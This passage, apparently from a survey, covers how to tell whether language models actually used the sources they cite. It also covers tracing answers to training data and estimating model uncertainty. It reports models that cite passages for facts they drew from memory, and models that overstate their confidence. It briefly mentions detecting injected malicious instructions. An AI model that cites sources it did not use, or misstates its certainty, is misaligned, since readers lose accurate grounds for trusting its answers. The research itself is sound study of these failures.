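A more direct test for answers from memory is to change the fact in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered with a date, replaced that date with a false one in every retrieved passage, and asked again. The model used the passages if it gives the false date, or its weights if it repeats the original.

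The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest of five Qwen2.5 models to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models attached citations to 89–100% of these answers, about as often as to answers that came from the passages. A citation from these models therefore did not indicate that the fact came from a document.

The rates depend on how false the date is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved the date by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. A model may be right to ignore a passage that is wrong by a century, in which case its only fault is citing it. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a better answer, with the passage's date, the date from its weights, and a warning that the source seemed wrong.

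An automatic support checker did no better than chance at distinguishing the two kinds of answer. Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is inherent in support checking, but in their test the cited passages contradicted the answers from memory, so a checker that compared dates properly would have caught those answers. Their argument holds better for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree and even a perfect support checker would find nothing wrong.

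### Removing a source

Researchers can also estimate how much each source influenced a statement. The simplest method, leave-one-out, removes one source and compares the probability that the model assigns to the same statement s:

influence of source i = log p(s | all sources) − log p(s | all sources but i).

Suppose the model gives "1931" a probability of 0.4 as the opening year of the bridge when it has no documents, and 0.9 when its input includes a page with the date. The page's influence is ln 0.9 − ln 0.4 = 0.81. A source that doesn't change the probability has an influence of 0.

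Scoring n sources takes n further runs of the model, which requires a lot of computation for long inputs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation more than 300-fold by reusing earlier calculations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one.

The method fails when two sources contain the same fact. Suppose pages A and B both date the bridge to 1931. The probability is 0.9 with both pages in the input and 0.88 with either one alone. Removing A lowers the log-probability by only log 0.9 − log 0.88 ≈ 0.02, because B still gives the date, and removing B does the same. Both pages look irrelevant, although removing them together would bring the probability back down to 0.4.

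Long documents often state a fact in more than one place, so a model can still answer correctly when the listed source is covered. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four models on pages from reports that repeated the needed fact. The models kept 76–94% of their correct answers when the place a benchmark listed as the source was covered, but only 20–53% when every known copy was covered. For 41–56% of the correct answers, covering only the listed source would have suggested that the answer didn't depend on the fact in the document, while covering every known copy showed that it did. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, on documents chosen because they contained copies. In a broader sample, about one question in five had a copy of the fact outside the listed source. Even covering every copy can't show which one the model read.

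One fix is the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, which averages a source's effect over the different orders in which the sources could be added. Adding page A first raises the log-probability by 0.79, and adding it after B raises it by 0.02, so its score is the average, about 0.41. Page B gets the same score, and the two sum to the full 0.81. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses such scores to decide which passages to keep in a model's input, and compares them with leave-one-out on duplicated evidence. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added source, so in practice software has to sample them. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation for search products by having a language model rate how well each source supports each point of the answer. Its scores therefore divide credit according to support, and a source can support the answer without having influenced it.

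ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ContextCite*, also removes many sources at once:

1. Remove each sentence of the input with probability one half, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the statement. Do this for 32 random selections.
2. Convert each p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and is easier to fit.
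3. Fit a linear formula, b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, to the 32 results, where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if it was not. A penalty pushes most of the weights w to zero.
4. Use wᵢ as the influence of sentence i.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for an input of 98 sentences, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The scores predicted the effect of removing sentences better than several alternatives did.

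Duplicate pages still distort the scores, though less than with leave-one-out. Pages A and B are both missing in about a quarter of the random selections, so the method picks up the drop and gives each page roughly half the credit. But a linear formula can't represent "either page is enough", so it predicts that removing A alone would cause half the drop, when it causes almost none. Yuan and colleagues found this splitting in practice. When the fact had a copy, the listed source received about a third of the score it would otherwise get.

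Cohen-Wang and colleagues also describe a failure on inferences. In the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first. The first sentence remains when the software removes the source, so the software may not attribute the age to the source.

### Reading attention and asking the model

Other methods use the model's internal calculations. As a model generates a token, its attention mechanism assigns each earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step of the calculation. Adding up the weights on each source gives a rough measure of use. Gradient methods estimate how much the statement's probability would change if the numbers representing a source changed slightly. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on another small model, Phi-3-mini.

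*OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the attention approach to images, audio and video. For each sentence, the method adds up the attention on each source across the last third of the network's layers. It flags sources that get at least 1.5 times the average attention of the others of the same kind. The researchers tested it by hiding the top-ranked sources and measuring how far the probability of the answer fell, compared with hiding random ones. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the method achieved 77–96% of the effect of leave-one-out, without the 16 to 41 extra runs that leave-one-out needed. It transferred unevenly to a second model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, where on documents it reached only a quarter of the effect of the removal methods until the researchers fitted new attention weights. The method also needs access to the network, so outsiders can't use it to audit a closed chatbot.

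Yan and colleagues also compared the sources that OmniTrace picked with those that the models cited. Removing OmniTrace's picks from the documents given to Qwen2.5-Omni reduced the probability of its answer 1.7 times as much as removing the cited sources. For MiniCPM-o, removing the cited sources reduced it more. Whether a model's citations or its attention better show what it used can therefore depend on the model.

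None of these methods reliably identifies answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues tested ten methods on the answers from their altered-date test and scored each by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages (0.5 is guessing). Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best method compared the probability of the disputed date with and without all the passages, and averaged 0.79. That is too inaccurate to rely on when perhaps one answer in ten comes from memory. The comparison also measures what the model could have answered without the passages, and a model that has memorized 1931 may still have copied it from a passage.

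Asking the model what it used also works badly, at least without special training. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (*Did the Model Use That?*, 2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and asked again several times to see whether it had mattered. When it had, nine of the models named it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 named it in 55%, but also in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference. Training four small open models on examples with corrected statements raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on the two kinds of case, to between 0.85 and 0.90. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best of the eleven leading models scored 0.66. The leading models were reporting on users' suggestions, which is a different task from citing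 web pages.

Matching influence to a citation is even harder when an agent searches in several steps. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) measured how much each document an agent had read mattered by deleting it and replaying the rest of the search. This measure had almost no correlation (−0.026) with a standard score of the document's usefulness for the question. A page can matter because it contains a name that the agent searches for next, even though there is no reason to cite the page in the final answer.

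### When a reader needs faithfulness

A reader who wants to know when the bridge opened can follow the link and check. If the page is reliable and gives 1931, the claim is as well supported as if the model had copied the date from it. People often remember a fact and find a reference for it later. For this reader, a correct citation is enough, and the unsupported citations in the previous section are a bigger problem than unfaithful ones.

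Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model did not draw from it. This seems too strong. If a model learned a date in training and the cited page independently gives the same date, the agreement is evidence for the date. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that a model's agreement with a user's suggestion supports it only if the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion.

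When a model has several sources to choose from, a correct citation can mislead even a reader who checks it. Suppose the model retrieves five pages, four that date a bridge to 1932 and one that dates it to 1931. If it answers 1931 from its weights and cites the one page that agrees, a reader who follows the link will find the date confirmed and won't learn about the other four pages.

Faithfulness also matters to people who can't check a source themselves. Wallat and colleagues give the examples of law and medicine, where judging whether a document supports a claim can take expertise. A patient who can't assess a clinical guideline may take the citation as a sign that the model based its advice on the guideline, when the advice may have come from the model's weights.

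Whether the model used the source it cites also matters to anyone who runs a system on documents that change. Suppose a company's handbook gives a notice period of 30 days, and two chatbots both answer "30 days" and cite the handbook. Both would get perfect scores for correct citations, even if one took the figure from the handbook and the other had it in its weights. If the company then extends the period to 60 days and updates the handbook, the first chatbot will answer 60, while the second may still answer 30 and cite the new handbook.

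Knowing what influenced a wrong answer helps to find the cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the input, and ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They also gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most affected its answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model judged this more accurately than when it had the whole input. If the sentences that most influenced a statement do not support it, the model may have misread them.

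## Tracing statements back to training data

A chatbot that answers without search draws its facts from its weights, which don't record where those facts came from. If a user asks for references, the chatbot often makes them up. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which models invented 86% to 91% of such references and misattributed 24% to 46% of the real ones. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, but models' weights still don't record sources.

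The documents behind a model's answer are somewhere in its training data. Researchers look for them by searching the data for the answer's wording, by estimating which training examples made the answer more likely, or by training the model to name the documents itself.

The "source" of a statement can mean two things, much as it did for retrieved pages. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds documents that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the data that shaped the model's behaviour. For example, a local history page that dates the bridge to 1931 supports the answer "1931", but the model may have learned the date from that page, from another one, or from no single page.

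### Searching for the model's words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, publishes the training data of its OLMo models. This allowed Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, to build a tool that highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in that data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool works in five steps:

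1. **Find the longest matches.** The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data. A stretch may not run on past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the software drops any stretch that lies inside a longer match.
2. **Keep the rare ones.** For each stretch, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens. Long stretches with unusual words get the lowest products, and the software keeps the lowest ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
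3. **Fetch documents.** It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** It joins overlapping stretches into one highlight and combines extracts from the same document.
5. **Rank.** It orders the documents by how well they match the question and answer as a whole, using BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight.

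Scanning trillions of tokens for every answer would take far too long, so the researchers list every position in the data in advance, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the software looks up where the rest of the answer, from that word on, would fall in this list. One of the two entries next to that place must have the longest matching opening, so each starting word needs only one lookup. On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, tracing took 4.46 seconds per answer.

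The documents it finds are often only loosely relevant. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 0 to 3, and the first document for each answer averaged 1.82, while the top five averaged 1.50. A human expert who rated an earlier version gave averages of 1.90 and 1.43.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A page with the words "opened in 1931" may be about a different bridge, or it may be wrong. The model might also have written the same sentence without that page. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that language models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it in that exact form.

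The warning is in some tension with the rest of the paper, which justifies text matching by arguing that matching documents are likely to be influential, and gives fact-checking as its first example use. In that example, OLMo writes that the Space Needle dates from the 1962 World Fair, and the user opens a matching web page to check. Checking this way is sensible if the user reads the page and considers who wrote it, as with any search result, because the highlight alone shows only that someone once wrote those words.

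Exact matching also misses documents that word the same fact differently. If the only relevant page reads "the bridge carried its first traffic in 1931", the tool may find nothing useful for "the bridge opened in 1931". The problem is easy to measure in code, because renaming variables doesn't change what a program does but breaks a long match into short fragments that many files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compared OLMoTrace with a method based on partial overlap, using a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower on snippets longer than 15 tokens. On unaltered text, a rebuilt version of OLMoTrace in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found the source of all 192 passages.

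*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests how well search methods can find the document behind a model's answer when the wording differs. The researchers used language models to write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine open models on them, and then asked those models questions. The collection included decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but lacked the fact in question. Some questions were indirect or buried in irrelevant text. The strongest standard search method put a correct document in its top ten 37.3% of the time, and a ranker that the researchers trained partly on the decoys did so 52.2% of the time. The collection held thousands of documents, whereas OLMo's training data holds billions.

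### Estimating influence

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. This is the leave-one-out test from the previous section, applied to the training data instead of the input, and every document tested would cost a full training run. An influence function estimates the outcome without retraining. The influence of a training example z on an answer a is

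∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how the loss on z would change if that weight increased slightly. If z and a have similar gradients, adjusting the weights to make one more likely also makes the other more likely, and the score is high. H, the Hessian, describes how the loss over the whole training set curves as the weights change. Some adjustments raise that loss more than others, and multiplying by the inverse of H corrects for this. A positive score means that removing z should make the answer less likely.

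For a model with 8 billion weights, H has 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, TrackStar, developed at Google DeepMind. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. It also scales all the gradients to the same length, because long and irrelevant documents tend to have large gradients and would otherwise rank highest.

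The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight model on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. They scored all 365 million passages in C4 for their influence on the model's predictions of 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. The compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes.

The researchers judged each method by the ten passages it ranked highest for each fact. They used a separate model to check whether any of the ten stated the fact. They also measured how much one more training step on each passage raised the probability of the correct answer, and averaged this over the ten.

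| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (search by meaning) | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but much worse at finding passages that change the prediction. Its weaker effect on predictions isn't just due to picking poor examples. In a second experiment, on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers already knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

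The second measure probably favours TrackStar, though, because a training step moves the weights along the gradient, and TrackStar ranks passages by how similar their gradients are to the answer's. The step also comes after training has finished, so it measures which passages would change the model now, and these may not be the passages it learned the fact from. If the model learned the bridge's date early on, training on the same page again would change little. Chang and colleagues suspect that this happens with very common facts, for which TrackStar returned fewer supporting passages.

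### Why influential documents often don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues examined the passages TrackStar found and saw that many affect an answer by making it a more likely guess. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40% contained at least part of one of the two names involved. For example, a page that repeats the word "English" many times makes "English" a more likely answer to any question about a language.

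Other passages supported an inference. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa when asked where Alemayehu Shumye died. The top passage was about another Alemayehu, a professor in California, which suggests that the model guessed an Ethiopian city from the first name. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Some results were irrelevant. For a question about the city where Cadillac began, the top passage was a notice about a podcast.

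The two sets of documents therefore differ partly because influence estimates are inaccurate and partly because models answer from loose associations. The sets overlapped more as the models grew and trained for longer, so they may differ less in today's much larger models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked influence estimates against retraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained it again without the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, such as Paris and France. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. The first model had learned 261 facts that the second had not, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Yet among the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for each fact, only 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned just one.

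Some of the sentences with one name may have helped, since the researchers had removed many of those as well. Others look like a side effect of the method. About a fifth of the top results were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The software scales all gradients to the same length to stop long documents from dominating, but this gives a single name in a very short text enough weight to put that text among the top results.

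Influence functions also have theoretical problems. The formula assumes that training minimized the loss, but developers rarely train that far. It estimates the leave-one-out effect, which is how the model would change if one document were removed from training, and that effect varies with the randomness of training. When several documents state the same fact, each can look unimportant because the others remain when it is removed.

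*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the training data. Different methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim about what a model learned from. This would matter in a copyright dispute, for example.

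### Training a model to name its documents

A developer can try to train a model to name the source of a statement, instead of reconstructing the source afterwards. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. They created 100,000 short documents, each containing a few facts about several invented people, and gave each document a code made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They continued the model's training on these documents with the codes inserted. They then used examples from half of the documents to train it to answer a question and add the code of the document that contains the answer.

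On questions about the other half, the model's first choice of code was right for 47.3% of those it answered correctly. The method used software to restrict the model to existing codes, and included several versions of each document with the sentences shuffled. Putting the code once at the end of each document barely worked, apparently because the model linked it to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating the code after every sentence worked, but it added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A less demanding alternative was to have the model write out the rest of the document from memory before giving the code, but this slows down every answer.

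Each fact appeared in only one document, so a correct code identified the only place where the model could have learned it. In real training data, the same fact often appears in several documents. Huang and colleagues tested the idea on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, using titles instead of codes. Adding the title at the end of each document, or sometimes at several points within it, helped little. Training on a large number of practice questions written by language models worked better. Some questions gave a title and asked about the document's contents, and others required an answer that cited several documents by title. The table shows the share of citations that were correct for Qwen-2.5-7B and for GPT-4.1, which did not have this training.

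| Documents | No training on the documents | Title added to each document | Practice questions added | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| New documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% | – |

Wikipedia is a special case because a model can guess an article's title, which is usually the name of its subject. GPT-4.1's answers about scientific papers averaged 93 out of 100 for accuracy, as judged by GPT-4.1 itself, but none of its citations were right. The researchers had restricted Qwen to real titles but couldn't do the same with GPT-4.1.

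Even the best method got about 70% of its citations wrong. True accuracy may be somewhat higher for the papers and the new documents, because the scoring there accepted only one document per question even if another also supported the answer. The practice questions came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times the size of the original documents, and results were still improving at sixteen times. Once trained, the model needs no search, while a comparable system with retrieval processes about 130 times as much input per question. Citing retrieved documents worked better when the search results were good, but the model's remembered citations were more useful when the results were poor.

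Huang and colleagues hope that such citations will link answers to training data, but the model still produces the citation after the answer. It could state a fact it learned from many places and then add a title that fits, which would be post-rationalization even though no documents were retrieved. Their model named the correct title 95% of the time when given a whole document, but 54% of the time when given only a question and its own answer, so it had memorised many titles that it could not connect to individual facts.

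### Who can trace a model

Searching a model's training data requires access to that data, and computing influence scores requires the weights as well. Teaching a model to name its training documents is possible only for those who can train it. Nearly all the work described above therefore used Ai2's models or models that the researchers had trained themselves, at least in part.

Outside researchers can search a model's training data only if it is public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) needed texts that the model OLMo 2 had never seen, so it searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the model's main training data for overlaps of 40 words or more. It found and replaced 156 texts that the model had seen. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data, so *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) used a public collection as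 a stand-in and could not confirm that the passages Llama 2 reproduced came from its training data.

Few developers publish their training data, though no reliable count seems to exist. Ai2 still publishes its own. Its *Olmo 3* announced a family of models in November 2025 with "full traceability back to training data". *Introducing Olmicro* followed on 30 November 2026 with five small models that Ai2 describes as fully open, the largest with 2.7 billion weights. The best-known commercial chatbots run on much larger models with proprietary training data, so their users can't trace answers this way. Their developers could run a tool like OLMoTrace on that data and show users the results.

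The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. A summary might show that a model was trained on local history websites, but nobody can search it for a particular page about a bridge.

### What this kind of tracing is good for

Most recent work is meant to help developers, not readers. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is most useful for finding which properties make training data valuable, so that developers can choose better data for the next model. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described how Matlin's group traced a model's social reasoning largely to writing with a lot of dialogue. Matlin and colleagues say their proposal fails if selection rules derived from attribution do no better than rules that take less computation, when the total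 computation is the same. They have not yet run that comparison.

Developers can also look for the data behind unwanted behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that was half harmful, such as bad medical advice. Standard influence scores tend to be high for examples that only share wording with the query, so the researchers instead measured influence on an internal signal for a trait such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models behave substantially better. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples from a late stage of training, and to test fixes.

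Removing whole documents can be less effective than targeting individual tokens. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in which deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while targeting individual tokens during training reduced it by a factor of four to ten.

None of these studies shows that tracing answers to training data lowers a model's hallucination rate. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists "hallucination reduction" among the benefits of linking outputs to data, but this is more a hope than a measured result. Liu and colleagues state that OLMoTrace is not meant to improve the model's answers.

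The nearest thing to evidence that source tracing reduces hallucination comes from source-aware training. Khalifa and colleagues' model answered 88.8% of questions correctly with codes in its training text and 80.9% without. They suspect the codes tied the model more closely to its training data. But when they replaced the surname codes with random numbers, accuracy rose to 95.9% while the citations got worse, so better answers did not depend on better citations. Huang and colleagues' model also became more accurate, probably because the practice questions repeated the same facts in many forms.

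Tracing a hallucination may also find nothing that a developer can fix. Chang and colleagues ran TrackStar on 1,592 questions where their model's answer had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, it found a passage that supported the answer, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian". Far more of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the answers were guesses based on fragments. A developer could correct or delete a single mistaken page that gave a wrong date for the bridge, but would have no page to correct if the date came from thousands of pages about other bridges of the same period.

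## Estimating uncertainty from a model's answers

Source tracing fails when no source can be found, and most people can't search the training data of the chatbots they use. But estimating uncertainty requires only the model's own output. Someone can read an answer's token probabilities, ask the same question several times and compare the answers, or ask the model how sure it is. Each method produces a confidence score, which should be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

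### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the model's record, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 70% are right. To measure this, researchers sort N answers into bands by confidence. In each band b, which holds n_b answers, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The weighted average of the gaps is the expected calibration error:

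Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as one half.

A confidence score can be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every right answer has the same score as every wrong one.

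A model can also overestimate its chance of success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. After the researchers removed faulty questions and problems that already had solutions, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

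| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The probabilities were far too high, but the AUROC was 0.714, so a mathematician could still have used them to decide which problems to try first. Nine successes is a small sample for judging a ranking. The model also chose problems for which its own estimates were high, which favours overestimates.

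Poor calibration is easier to fix than a low AUROC, which means the scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well. A developer with enough answers graded for correctness can rescale the scores, for instance by displaying 40% wherever the model states 80%. But rescaling doesn't change the AUROC if the scores stay in the same order.

### Token probabilities

Token probabilities are the uncertainty signal that takes the least extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's confidence in option B. For a free-form answer, the software can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, or equivalently add their logarithms.

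The product of the token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a long sentence looks more doubtful than a short one with the same content. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the logarithms instead of adding them, but the average can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model writes a ten-token sentence about when a bridge opened. Nine of the tokens are nearly certain, and the year has a probability of 0.4. The average is equivalent to 0.4^(1/10) ≈ 0.91 per token, which looks confident even though the year is more likely wrong than right. Some methods use the least likely token instead, which would catch the year but would also flag an unusual choice of words in a correct sentence.

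Liao and Vaughan raised the problem that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. Many commercial developers also don't release them.

### Agreement among repeated answers

One way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times, which anyone who can use a chatbot can do. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method that samples several outputs and looks for sentences that the other outputs contradict. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it has learned well, while invented details vary between attempts.

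The comparison has to ignore differences in wording. Yona and colleagues define the model's confidence in an answer A as

1 − (share of repeated answers that contradict A).

Suppose someone asks a model about the bridge ten times and gets answers that are worded differently but give 1931 six times, 1932 three times and 1935 once. The confidence is 0.6 for 1931, 0.3 for 1932 and 0.1 for 1935.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, tested whether wrong answers vary more than right ones. They asked ten small models 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each, and used software to convert each answer into a point in space, with similar meanings close together. Right answers clustered more tightly than wrong ones. Using 30 to 50 answers already marked right or wrong, they could classify the rest with high accuracy.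 The method is more useful for labelling research data than for warning readers, because anyone who can mark 30 answers to a question already knows the answer.

Ricco and colleagues also kept only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. They therefore left out cases where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, which is when agreement is most misleading. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur under any phrasing. It calls the recurring kind "confabulation", which is confusing because the best-known work on repeated answers uses that word for errors that vary.

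### Semantic entropy

That work is by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define confabulations as claims that are wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread, and semantic entropy measures the spread over meanings:

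1. Sample several answers to the same question. The study used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If token probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the answers instead.
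4. With P(c) as the figure for group c, compute −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

For the ten answers about the bridge, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different years would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Ten answers that all give 1931 would give 0, however much their wording varied. So would ten answers that all give 1932, although they are all wrong.

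The result is a score for the question, not for any particular answer, so a reader who got "1935" would see the same 0.90 as one who got "1931".

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six models and five sets of questions in trivia, biology, arithmetic and other fields. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping. The version based only on the share of answers in each group did about as well as the full one, so the method also works on closed chatbots. The models were early, such as LLaMA 2 Chat, and the researchers withheld the reference passages that came with some questions because the models made too few errors to study when given them.

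The grouping step can go wrong. When asked about the launch of a television service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. A blog post of the same title (2024) by OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, describes a case where the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although the question was which of them encephalitis affects. OATML estimates that the method takes roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer, although five samples are usually enough.

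Semantic entropy can't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If many websites have copied the wrong date for the bridge, a model trained on them may answer 1932 every time. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that AI's most dangerous failures come when a system does something bad while being confident and systematic.

### Asking the model for a number

A user can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. In one variant, P(True), the software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". P(True) averaged 0.698 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, well below semantic entropy, but it improved with model size and may do better on current models.

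More often, the model states its confidence as a percentage. It generates this percentage the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may depend on the wording of the request as much as on the chance of error. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Entropy computed from their token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better.

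For some chat models, stated confidence can be a better measure of uncertainty than token probabilities, according to earlier work cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). The paper recommends treating the stated number as one noisy observation.

Larger models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered calculations, physical puzzles, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model minimises its expected score by stating its true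 chance of being right.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

A perfectly calibrated model can still score worse than the random guesser, because the Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration. The model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time, for example, would score 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. But the expected score of a perfectly calibrated model can't exceed 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show poor calibration. Nearly all of its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%.

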